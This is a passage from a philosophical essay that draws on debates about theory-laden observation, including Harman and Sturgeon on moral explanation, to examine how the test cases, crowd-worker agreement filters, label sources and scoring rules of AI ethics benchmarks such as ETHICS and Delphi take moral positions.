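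Paul Churchland replied to Fodor in 1988 that a perceptual system may be closed to a person's beliefs and still have assumptions built in. If everyone's visual system contains the same assumptions, people will agree about what they see because they share a bias, as they do about the two lines. Churchland also argued that perception can change slowly even if a new belief doesn't change it at once. People who wear lenses that invert the visual field gradually learn to get around in them, and trained musicians come to hear structure in music that other listeners miss.

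Churchland's distinction between neutrality and consensus also applies to moral labels. Nearly everyone condemns lying to a pensioner to get her savings, but they may agree because they share a moral assumption rather than because they make none. Consensus still makes a label neutral between an evaluation's users, even if it would not have met Churchland's standard of neutrality.

Whether beliefs affect vision matters less in science than it used to. Norton points out in *The Terminal Obsession* (2025) that nobody had to judge by eye whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves in 2015. Its two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded matching signals, and a statistical analysis put the probability that noise would produce such a match below two in a million. The question probably matters even less for AI evaluation, because an annotator who labels the hospital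 item reads a text, and her ethics doesn't change how the letters look. But her moral views can still affect which details she notices and how she understands words such as "lie" and "suffer".

### Why dependence on theory need not be circular

Even if every measurement depends on theory, scientists can still find evidence against what they believe. When a doctor who suspects an infection takes the patient's temperature, the reading depends on a theory about how mercury responds to heat. It doesn't depend on the theory that the patient has an infection, so it can count against that diagnosis. The test would be circular only if the assumptions behind the reading guaranteed the result.

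Circularity is a more serious worry when the disputed theory is close to the measurement. Joseph Priestley thought burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to think they take up oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which the experimenter adds nitric oxide to a gas sample in a tube over water and notes how the water level changes. Priestley believed the change measured phlogiston and Lavoisier later believed it measured oxygen, but Lavoisier still reported the same water levels as Priestley.

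Norton calls this "winding back". Scientists return to an earlier stage of the measurement that they can describe without using either of the competing theories. His example is Dayton Miller, who reported in 1926 that he had detected the ether, a medium that physicists had once thought carried light and that had no place in Einstein's theory of relativity. Miller's evidence was a shift in a pattern of light and dark bands. Supporters and critics of relativity could agree that such a shift, if real, would count against Einstein. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had caused it. Norton thinks that cases like this refute Feyerabend. The statement "the bands shifted" relies on some theory, but scientists can use it to compare the theories in dispute because it relies on neither of them.

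Scientists can even assume the theory they are testing without guaranteeing the result. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiments on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, yet he might well have found that it doesn't. LIGO's researchers use models based on general relativity to extract signals from their data, then use those signals to test the same models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jamee Elder's account of how they deal with this problem. They subtract the modelled signal from the data and check whether the remainder looks like noise, since anything else could mean that the model is wrong. They also check whether the low- and high-frequency parts of the signal lead to the same conclusions about the objects that produced it.

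Sometimes assumptions do determine the result. Elizabeth Anderson describes how researchers who assume divorce is bad for families may ask people only about its bad effects. Such a study cannot find that divorce improved anyone's life, even if it did. Anderson objects to values held so dogmatically that no evidence could count against them, not to researchers having values at all.

Other researchers can often detect such errors. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported faint flashes on a screen and took them as evidence that silicon and some other elements give off particles under bombardment. Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw no flashes in similar experiments. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at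 nearly the same rate in both, which discredited their data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers of science tend to accept that evidence is theory-laden, and that it has to be. A number in a notebook becomes evidence about a patient only when someone uses background assumptions to interpret it as a temperature. Such evidence still constrains theories, as long as the assumptions don't guarantee the result whatever the world is like. Evidence that depends on value judgements, such as toxicologists' decisions about how much evidence of harm is enough, also constrains theories under the same condition. If moral judgements depended on theory only in the way thermometer readings do, the sceptic could infer very little from that dependence.

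### Harman's burning cat

Gilbert Harman asked in *Ethics and observation* (1977) whether people can test moral principles as scientists test hypotheses. He considers the principle that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. Suppose a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. Now suppose that five patients need organs, and the doctor could save them by cutting up a healthy man who has come in for routine tests. That seems plainly wrong, which counts against the principle.

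These thought experiments compare a principle with people's feelings about imagined cases, much as an annotator does when she labels the hospital item. Harman asked whether moral principles can also be tested in the world. In his example, you turn a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

Harman accepts that such a moral observation is theory-laden, but he thinks this puts it at no disadvantage to a scientific observation. To see children burning a cat, you need to know something about children, cats, gasoline and fire. The concept of wrongness also gets its content from a wider set of beliefs. When an observation conflicts with a principle, people sometimes revise the principle and sometimes decide they misjudged the case, as scientists do.

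Ordinary factual beliefs affect moral observations too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives the example of a father hugging his child, which looks good until the observer learns that the father has a criminal record of incest. Some philosophers hold that perception can directly justify moral beliefs like these. Critics such as Daniel Wodak object that this view cannot explain how people form justified beliefs about trolley cases, since nobody sees them happen. Defenders can reply that perception justifies only some moral beliefs, but this doesn't help with most AI benchmarks, because annotators read about their cases and don't witness them.

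Harman then contrasts ethics with science. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." His thought is evidence for his theory because the best explanation of why he had it includes a proton that caused the trail. If his training and expectations could explain the thought just as well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for one. Harman thinks the cat case is like this, because what you saw and your moral upbringing together explain why you thought "That's wrong". The actual wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to the explanation, and it cannot affect your eyes as a proton can through its trail.

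He considers the objection that the children may have burned the cat because it was wrong. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true. He also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't affect anyone's eyes either, but physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations indirectly support it. Nobody seems to need moral principles to explain observations in a similar way.

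If Harman is right, the label on the hospital item is evidence about the annotator, not about comforting lies. LaCroix and Luccioni reached a similar conclusion about the Moral Machine data. But Harman was not a moral sceptic. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman went on to identify moral properties with descriptive ones, which can explain observations in the ordinary way.

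### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon thought that moral facts do help explain people's judgements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 6 Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have held had the assumption been false. Sturgeon argues that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews had he not been morally depraved, so his depravity is relevant to explaining the order. Similarly, the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been a less terrible institution.

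The cat example also passes the test, because two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and you would not have judged their act wrong.

Harman could insist that we suppose instead that the children burn the cat exactly as before but the act is not wrong. You would presumably still think it wrong. Sturgeon agrees, but says that this supposition makes our whole moral outlook wildly mistaken. If the physicist's theory were also wildly mistaken, and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still think he had seen a proton. Sturgeon concludes that Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

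Some critics reply that a non-moral explanation is always available. They say the cat's pain explains your judgement, so we don't also need the wrongness to explain it. Cline notes Sturgeon's answer that the same reasoning would get rid of psychological states, because physical states of the brain would explain everything that psychological states do. Few people want to give up beliefs and desires on this ground.

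Sturgeon's reply is a good answer to the claim that moral judgements can never be responses to moral facts. It is less useful to benchmark designers, because applying his test requires moral background beliefs. Suppose one annotator marks the comforting lie wrong. She says that if the reply had not been wrong, it would have been truthful, and she would not have marked it wrong. Another annotator marks the lie right. He says that if it had not been right, it would have been a selfish lie, perhaps one that protected the hospital from a lawsuit, and he would not have marked it right. Each annotator passes the test by their own beliefs. Physicists who read a cloud chamber largely share the background theory, but these annotators disagree about the very beliefs they need to apply the test.

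### Cruelty and betrayal

Philosophers call a moral term thin if it evaluates something without describing it, as "wrong" does. Thick terms, such as "cruel", seem to do both. Someone who calls an act cruel conveys that it was bad and that it involved something like indifference to suffering. The most persuasive moral explanations use thick terms. For example, kindness plausibly encourages friendship, and racial oppression plausibly caused protest in apartheid South Africa. Another example that Cline discusses, "He did it because he was no damn good", seems to express disapproval more than it explains the act.

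If evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel", then people who observe cruelty seem to observe something evaluative. Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation comes from attitudes that speakers and listeners share, not from the word's meaning. He relies partly on a test from linguistics. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee" implies that she drank some. So do "Anna doesn't regret drinking instant coffee" and "Does Anna regret drinking instant coffee?" An implication that survives negation and questioning is probably something the speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. Väyrynen applies the test to words such as "lewd". If someone says that a show isn't lewd, listeners still gather that lewdness would have been bad. Cline acknowledges that Väyrynen's view is controversial but accepts it for the sake of argument, and concludes that the explanations using thick terms don't show that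 there are irreducible moral properties.

The dispute affects how designers of evaluations can word their questions. Suppose annotators have to answer the question "Did the assistant betray the daughter's trust?" An annotator who disapproves of comforting lies might answer yes, because the assistant told the daughter something false about her own father. One who approves might answer no, because the daughter asked for comfort and got it. They don't disagree about what the assistant said. If Väyrynen is right, the designers could in principle replace "betray" with a description that both annotators would apply to the same replies. Other philosophers think that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation, and that someone who doesn't share the outlook behind a thick term may not know how to extend it to new cases. If they are right, the designers could not remove the evaluation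 just by rewording the question.

Even a successful rewording would change what the test measures. Both annotators can give the same answer to "Did the assistant state something false that the daughter would rely on?", but a regulator can't tell from that answer whether the reply was acceptable.

### Calibrating the judges

In science, a doubtful observation can often be checked against something else. Astronomers used to time by eye when a star crossed the meridian, its highest point in the sky, and careful observers persistently got different results. Norton reports that Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant David Kinnebrook recorded times 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than his own. This mattered because a one-second timing error could put a ship at the equator off by 0.29 miles. Friedrich Bessel later realised that constant differences between observers were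 normal and not caused by carelessness, and astronomers began to measure and correct for them.

At first astronomers could measure only the difference between one observer's times and another's. They knew that Kinnebrook recorded later times than Maskelyne, but not which of them was closer to the truth. By 1887, William Christie had described a device with artificial stars whose true crossing times were known. An astronomer could time these stars, find out how far off he was, and correct his observations of real stars.

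Annotators are in the position of the astronomers before Christie's device. Researchers can measure how much more often one annotator condemns comforting lies than another does. They can also catch unreliable annotators with a check like Chadwick's, for example by slipping in versions of the case in which the assistant tells the truth and seeing whether anyone marks those as lies. But they have no equivalent of the artificial star, which would be a disputed moral case whose correct answer they could establish without relying on anyone's moral judgement. Moral judgements and instrument readings both depend on background beliefs. The main difference seems to be that people who suspect a moral judgement is wrong have no independent instrument with which to check it.

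A moral realist might suggest calibrating annotators on the easy cases. An annotator who approves of swindling pensioners is probably a poor judge of lies in general, just as a thermometer that shows 20 degrees in boiling water is useless. But two annotators who agree about swindlers and surprise parties can still disagree about a case in between, such as the grieving daughter's. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water give different readings in between, because the liquids expand differently. Physicists could investigate that difference with other instruments, such as gas thermometers, but the annotators have nothing comparable.

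The realist can also point out that we have several sources of moral evidence, including intuitions about cases, general principles, and what we know about the consequences of lying. When they agree, we can reasonably be more confident. But they are less independent of one another than a mercury thermometer and an electrical one. Someone brought up to hate deception may, because of that upbringing, have strict intuitions about lying, favor strict principles, and give great weight to the harm that lies do.

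### Testing the system or testing the standard

AI evaluations rarely use judgements about cases to test moral principles, the use discussed so far. Designers who give an assistant the hospital item want to learn about the assistant. They assume an answer to whether comforting lies are wrong and use it to grade the replies, much as the doctor assumes that mercury expands regularly when she takes her patient's temperature.

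The sceptic therefore cannot dismiss the result as circular. Suppose the designers assume that the assistant must never tell the daughter something false. That assumption doesn't determine how often the assistant will lie in the ten conversations, so the designers have to run the test to find out.

The charge of circularity would be fair if they used the scores to defend the standard. If they found that the most capable models agreed with nearly all their labels and took this as evidence that the labels were right, they would be testing the moral standard as well as the models. If developers had trained those models to give the same answers, the agreement would be as uninformative as a study of divorce that asks only about harm.

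Avoiding circularity doesn't make the evaluation neutral because, as Duhem argued about failed predictions, an unexpected result may be due to the thing under test or to an assumption behind the test. If a thermometer reads 45°C for a cheerful, active patient, the nurse blames the thermometer and fetches another. When an assistant gets a low score on the hospital item, a user who accepts the strict standard will blame the assistant. A user who thinks the lie was the decent reply will blame the standard, and no second instrument can show which of them is right.

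The two users can go back, as Priestley and Lavoisier did, to a result they both accept: in seven out of ten conversations, the assistant told the daughter that her father did not suffer. They may disagree about whether lies were the most important thing to count, but neither has to give up a moral view to accept the number. To judge the assistant by it, however, they still need a standard for comforting lies. The thermometer's physics is neutral in the relevant sense because the people who rely on the reading don't dispute it. A moral standard can serve the same purpose in an evaluation without circularity, even when many of the people who rely on the result reject that standard.

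## How test cases and labels take a moral position

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that nobody can choose the cases, labels and scoring rule of an evaluation without making moral judgements. For cases and labels, one can check this against the papers in which designers describe their own work. These papers contain many moral judgements, some disputed, but also mistakes and practical decisions that a critic could easily take for moral positions.

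### What goes into a test case

The broadest review of current practice is by Snoswell and colleagues. Between March and July 2025, they searched academic databases for papers published since 2020 that test the moral competence of language models. Two people screened the results with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and the researchers then checked the full texts by hand. They also followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The final set has 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024. The researchers left out some papers that covered only alignment or a model's moral or cultural identity, so their figures mainly describe tests of moral reasoning. A paper can appear in several rows of the table.

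| Feature of the evaluation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Artificial dilemmas, such as trolley problems | 37 | 54% |
| Staged everyday scenarios | 24 | 35% |
| Cases found in real-world sources | 14 | 20% |
| Cases organised by a chosen ethical or conceptual framework | 49 | 71% |
| Answers compared with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Test of whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

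Anyone who writes test cases has to decide what counts as a moral question. Delphi, a system that researchers in Seattle built to predict people's moral judgements, answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy. It answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, and also if you're Mormon. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that these are judgements about health and religious practice, not obviously about morality. Delphi's designers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), support their broad selection in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* by citing work in moral psychology which argues that there is no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. A devout Mormon might say that avoiding coffee is a duty to God and therefore a moral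 matter. Whether designers keep the coffee item or drop it, they take a side on what morality covers.

Test cases and labels also determine whose interests an evaluation includes. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built the utilitarianism part of their ETHICS dataset by having workers rank scenarios according to how pleasant they are for the person in them. One example ranks a first date during which the narrator has to text her mother above one that her mother attends. The ranking reflects the narrator's embarrassment but not her mother's worry or her date's discomfort, although utilitarians count everyone's well-being.

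The hospital item has a similar gap. It mentions the daughter's grief but not whether her father wanted her to know how he died, which matters to anyone who believes the dead have interests. It does at least have an AI assistant make the decision, whereas Snoswell and colleagues found that all but eight of the papers give models problems that a human would face. Such cases make it hard to account for Bok's worry that white lies do cumulative harm.

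Designers must then choose which facts to mention. Snoswell and colleagues use the term "moral packaging" for short descriptions that already highlight the morally relevant facts. Almost all the papers rely on such descriptions, and only one makes models pick out what matters from a raw stream of information. A real hospital record would contain pages of drug doses, blood results and notes on meals, but the hospital item contains only one entry, about severe pain. Designers who write it that way have decided that the pain is what matters, and not, say, that the father refused morphine so that he would be awake when his daughter came.

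According to *Position*, by Aidan Kierans and colleagues, evaluations can test only the features that their designers anticipated, and many moral theories specify which features count. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, might leave the father's refusal of morphine out of a test case, although someone who cares about respecting people's choices would want to know about it.

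Some effects of presentation don't reflect a moral standard. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing. Designers who use only text, as in 64 of the 69 papers, may therefore get misleading results. This would be a failure of construct validity, but it wouldn't favour any moral view.

However, the available answers can favour a moral position. ETHICS has two labels for its commonsense cases, depending on whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Delphi has a third, for acts that are up to the individual's discretion. Strict consequentialists have almost no use for this label because they think we must always do whatever has the best results. If the hospital item is a multiple-choice question with three replies, a model can't choose a fourth that many people might prefer, which is to ask the daughter how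 much she wants to know.

Most designers organise their cases by a framework. The most common, used in nine of the papers, is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Almost all the frameworks come from Western philosophy and psychology, although one paper draws on Sanskrit moral tales and another on traditional Chinese culture. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another survey, describes choosing an ethical theory as a value-laden decision about which values and goals to empower through AI. In 14 of the 69 papers, the designers use no framework. They still make that kind of decision when they pick some cases over others, but readers can't tell on what grounds.

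### Filtering for agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues covered several moral theories in their ETHICS dataset partly because people support different ones. The dataset has more than 130,000 examples on justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. They also wanted labels that most people would accept, so they looked for clear-cut cases. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, for example, on the assumption that the narrator isn't a firefighter on a rescue.

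Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the cases. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who had passed a qualification test. For the short commonsense cases, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took the longer commonsense cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, leaving out highly political or sexual posts. They then kept only the cases on which enough people agreed.

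| Category | What people judged | Condition for keeping a case |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
| Commonsense, short | whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | at least 4 of 5 workers agreed |
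| Commonsense, long | whether the person who posted was in the wrong | at least 100 votes, with 95% for one verdict |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character shows a given trait | all 3 workers agreed |
| Utilitarianism | which of two scenarios is more pleasant | a majority of 7 workers agreed with the ranking |

With arithmetic questions, such a filter would mostly remove badly written items and careless answers, but with moral questions it also removes cases on which careful people disagree. The workers' votes therefore decide both whether a case stays and which label it gets.

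Suppose designers put the hospital item through the filter for short commonsense cases, drawing five workers at random from a pool in which 60 per cent think the comforting lie is wrong. The probability that at least four say "wrong" is 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 34 per cent, and the probability that at least four say "not wrong" is 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or about 9 per cent. So the item has roughly a 42 per cent chance of staying in the dataset. If it stays, its label has about a one in five chance of being the minority's answer. A case on which 95 per cent of the workers agree would stay about 98 per cent of the time.

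The filter therefore makes the dataset less controversial, but some contested cases can get through, and their labels depend partly on which five workers the designers happened to draw. If the designers required all five to agree, the hospital item would survive only about 9 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer cases on which moral standards differ.

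The result also depends on whom the designers ask. Talat and colleagues point out that hostility to Roma people is common in much of Europe and the majority view in some areas. Workers from such an area might agree that it is fine to turn away a Roma tenant, and the case would pass the filter with a label that people elsewhere find appalling. If workers from a more divided area split evenly, the filter would probably remove the case. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories as ETHICS, also excludes examples on which the evaluations split. Japanese and American workers could therefore produce datasets with different cases, each of which looks uncontroversial to the group that produced it.

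To test how far their labels carry over to another country, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers from India relabel each short commonsense test case. The majority's answer matched the dataset's label 93.9 per cent of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and misunderstandings. The high agreement suggests that the labels aren't peculiar to one country. But the Indian workers saw only cases that had already passed the filter, so we can't infer how often they would agree with Americans about the cases it removed, or about mercy killing.

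A defender of ETHICS could say that leaving out contested cases is an advantage, because the designers can then write labels without choosing between disputed standards. This is a good defence if they claim only that a high-scoring model recognises acts which most people condemn, but not if they claim that the model has good values. Someone who regards euthanasia as murder would not call an assistant good just because it knows that stealing is wrong, and neither would someone who regards euthanasia as a right. By leaving euthanasia out, the designers have decided that an assistant can be good whatever it says on the topic, and both of these people would reject that.

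### Mistakes and moral disagreements

Labels can be wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's moral standard. *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, by Leif Hancox-Li and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the ETHICS dataset's categories for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Its labels differed from the crowd workers' on which scenario was more pleasant in 19 per cent of the utilitarianism pairs. It also classed 17 per cent of the utilitarianism prompts and 8 per cent of the deontology prompts as needing more context. A model could answer 18 per cent of the deontology prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible.

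The 19 per cent comes from a question about pleasantness, so it doesn't measure moral disagreement. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. People who dispute this ranking disagree about how someone would feel, not about what anyone ought to do. Some disagreement is also to be expected, because the filter for this category could keep a ranking even if three of seven workers rejected it. The sample was 100, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent.

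The deontology prompts about physical impossibilities are plain mistakes in test design. If a prompt lists carrying the school home every night among a teacher's duties, a model can reject it on physical grounds alone, without any concept of duty. People of every moral outlook can agree that such a prompt is a poor test of ethics.

Designers can repair a prompt that lacks context by adding information, but they then have to decide which information matters. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong would probably consider the hospital item complete as it stands, while someone who would allow some comforting lies might refuse to label it without knowing how fragile the daughter is.

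The designers take their most disputed moral position in these prompts when they define the categories. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin note that only hedonistic utilitarians think that pleasure and pain are all that matter. A utilitarian who cares whether people's desires are satisfied could accept every ranking and still deny that the prompts test utilitarianism. Similarly, a model does well in the deontology category by recognising reasonable rules and exceptions, but rule utilitarians also follow rules, which they select for their good consequences. The two theories differ on why a rule holds, and none of the prompts test that. So even if crowd workers corrected every label, a high score in these categories would be weak evidence that a model can apply the theories they are named after.

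### Whose answer becomes the label

In 52 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, researchers compared models' answers with a reference standard. Every possible source for that standard involves an assumption about whose moral judgement has authority.

Designers who use crowd workers to label test cases assume that widely shared judgements are a good guide to what is right, or that they should determine the label even if they are wrong. The designers also need a way to combine many judgements into one label. Snoswell and colleagues object that different methods give different results, that there is no neutral way to choose between them, and that the combined judgements can contradict one another even if each person's judgements are consistent.

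Suppose three annotators agree that the comforting lie is acceptable only if the daughter really consented to it and only if such consent excuses a lie. They judge the hospital item as follows.

| | Did she consent? | Does consent excuse the lie? | Was the lie acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
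| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are inconsistent with one another. If the designers count votes on the verdict, they will label the lie as wrong. If they count votes on each of the two reasons and infer the verdict from the results, they will label it as acceptable. The annotators' answers are the same either way, so the label depends on which method the designers choose.

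Designers could ask experts instead. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest that their own labels are more "expert" than the crowd workers' because they trained as academic philosophers. This is plausible for questions about what a theory implies, such as whether utilitarians care only about pleasure, but much less so for whether a first date with one's mother is worse than a birthday diagnosis. To rely on philosophers to decide whether to lie to the daughter, designers would have to assume that philosophical training makes people better at judging right and wrong. Even if it does, philosophers disagree about cases as well as theories, so designers would still have to choose which philosophers to ask.

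A developer's written principles can supply labels too. Designers who took their labels from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, would mark the comforting lie wrong even if most crowd workers approved of it. They could argue that a company may decide how its product behaves, much as a hospital may tell its staff what to say to relatives. That would justify the claim that the assistant does what its developer intended, but to conclude that it behaves well, they would also have to assume that the developer's principles are good. Someone also has to apply the principles to each case, for instance to decide whether it is dishonest to console the daughter and avoid her question.

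Snoswell and colleagues also describe a growing trend of using AI models to provide moral judgements or extend existing datasets. The authority of a model's labels has to come from outside the model. If the model learned from crowd workers, a designer who trusts its labels has to trust both the crowd and the model's ability to imitate it. If it follows a developer's principles, the designer has to trust the developer. Using a model makes labels cheap enough to produce in very large numbers, but they still need a human source of moral authority, and the model can make that source harder to identify.

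### Delphi and the claim to describe

Delphi's designers said they were describing people's moral judgements, not telling anyone what is right. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and the advice column Dear Abby. The collection also includes about 21,000 examples drawn from the short commonsense cases in ETHICS, so Delphi was trained partly on cases and labels that had passed another team's filter.

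Users can enter a situation into Delphi and get a verdict. It gives "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's OK" for killing a bear to save a child, and "It's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the annotators' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

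The designers modelled their approach on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's judgements about many cases, looks for patterns, and states them as general principles. Jiang and colleagues think this method is useful whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, the method may gradually approach them, and if there aren't, it can still give a consistent picture of what people believe.

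Talat and colleagues doubt that the Norm Bank could provide such a picture. It would need a representative sample of all situations that call for moral judgement, and nobody knows what such a sample would look like. Delphi also receives the situations as short snippets with little context, such as "stealing money if you are bored". Most annotators whose backgrounds are on record were white and American.

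Talat and colleagues' main criticism would apply even if the data were perfect. Training typically adjusts a system like Delphi to reduce the sum of −log p(j | s) over all the examples, where p(j | s) is the probability it gives to judgement j about situation s. The sum is smallest when the system gives high probability to the annotators' answers, so at best it learns what one population would have said at one time. But when someone asks about an action and the system answers "It's wrong", it has given a moral verdict, and Talat and colleagues argue that a verdict is normative by nature. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which responded to Delphi soon after its release, makes the same argument.

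Talat and colleagues add that a system trained this way implicitly treats the average opinion as correct, and they describe the result as "populism without democracy". Averaging works when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox can be weighed. But in the nineteenth century, a similar system could have learned to approve of slavery. Opinion on slavery changed because people argued with the majority, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it to account.

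In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that their aim is only descriptive. They accept that some philosophers, including Rawls, would use this kind of data to draw conclusions about what people ought to do, but say that this would require further arguments. In their 2025 article, they also defend the method as a way to reduce the role of researchers' own values. They argue that collecting many people's reactions to familiar situations involves fewer decisions about which principles deserve consideration than writing general rules does. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they made some value-laden choices. They describe the annotators as mainly educated, white and based in the United States, and they don't endorse the annotators' judgements as correct.

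The descriptive claim seems right about the data but questionable about the system. "Most of our annotators would call this wrong" is a report that someone with any moral view could accept, just as a committed voter can accept an opinion poll that goes against her party. Delphi could have given its answers in that form, but it gives them as verdicts, and its designers call the Norm Bank a "moral textbook". Their papers also describe the same result in both ways. The earlier paper describes the 92.8 per cent figure as the rate at which Delphi predicts "the correct judgment", while the 2025 article describes it as the rate at which Delphi matches crowd workers' labels, which is what the researchers measured.

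The reply that this method reduces the influence of researchers' values is also partly right, since a million judgements from many people probably reflect a research team's quirks less than a list of rules would. But it replaces the team's moral standard with the annotators', which does not help anyone who disputes the annotators' standard. The designers themselves were unwilling to rely on that standard entirely. They added examples from a dataset about racist and sexist remarks to reduce unjust biases, and acknowledged that goals such as equity can guide the selection of examples. Most readers will share that goal, but the designers must already have judged some of the crowd's attitudes to be wrong, and they couldn't have learned that by counting the crowd's answers.

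### Predicting a judgement and deriving one

*Position* separates two tasks conflated in the dispute over Delphi. In one, a model predicts P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a moral question q. In the panel of 200 hospice nurses, 120 would tell the grieving daughter the truth and 80 would lie. If j is "tell the truth", q is the hospital case and π is the panel, then P(j | q, π) is 0.6, and a model that estimates 0.58 has done well.

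In the other task, the model gets a moral theory T and must give a judgement and a justification that validly derives it from T's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. Under a theory that forbids all lies, the model should conclude that the assistant must not tell the daughter her father didn't suffer. That conclusion would be correct even if all 200 nurses disagreed.

A model can do either task without the other. It could predict the nurses' answers from patterns in its training data without being able to justify any of them, or reason correctly from a theory that hardly any nurse accepts. Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often use evidence of one ability to support claims about the other. For example, a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory might show that a model gives great weight to harm. But a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone, a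 Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means even if that would reduce the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three care about harm, so the questionnaire can't show whether the model can apply any of their principles.

Deriving judgements from a theory can be neutral in a limited way, because people who reject the theory can still agree on what follows from it, as an atheist can agree with a rabbi about what Jewish law forbids. But the designers have to choose which theories to include and decide what each one implies. A theory's supporters may disagree about its implications, as the dispute over pleasure and utilitarianism shows. A user who wants to know whether the assistant behaves well also has to decide whether the theory is true, or at least good enough to rely on.

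Testing how well a model predicts a population's judgements looks more promising, because the designer doesn't seem to need a moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that 60 per cent of the nurses would tell the truth, and that a model estimated 58 per cent.

But somebody has to choose π. Suppose that only 30 per cent of bereaved relatives would want the assistant to tell the truth. The same estimate of 58 per cent would then be nearly right about the nurses and badly wrong about the relatives. Jiang and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that researchers can vary the population, for instance from one country to the whole world, and get a different picture of shared morality. They think society should decide whether AI systems follow universal or local standards. That is reasonable, but society hasn't decided yet, and designers need to choose a population before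 they can collect any labels.

Someone also has to decide that matching the population is good. A historian can predict what a nineteenth-century slaveholder would have said about slavery without sharing his values, and a model could do the same. A good prediction is evidence of what the model knows about people. Snoswell and colleagues think current models understand morality far better than they behave, so we can't assume that a model that predicts kind answers will act kindly. Even if the model acts as the population would want, this counts in the model's favour only if the population is right or the population's judgement ought to settle the matter. LaCroix and Luccioni found the same gap in the Moral Machine data, between what people prefer a car to do and what it should do.

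Whether the choice of population takes a disputed moral position depends on what the users want to learn. A hospice that wants to know whether an assistant can predict how its own nurses would answer a relative can choose those nurses without relying on any view about lying. A developer that uses the same nurses' answers to certify an assistant for the general public has to hold that the nurses' judgement, rather than that of relatives or clergy, determines what the assistant should tell the daughter.

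## How scoring rules take a moral position

Two teams of designers can agree on every test case and every label and still disagree about which assistant did better. In the ten items about the grieving daughter, the ranking reversed when a lie lost a point and an evasion earned half a point. Besides scoring single replies, designers have to decide how to combine scores on different moral matters, what to do when people disagree about a case, and how confident a grader must be before passing a reply.

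### Weighing honesty against harm

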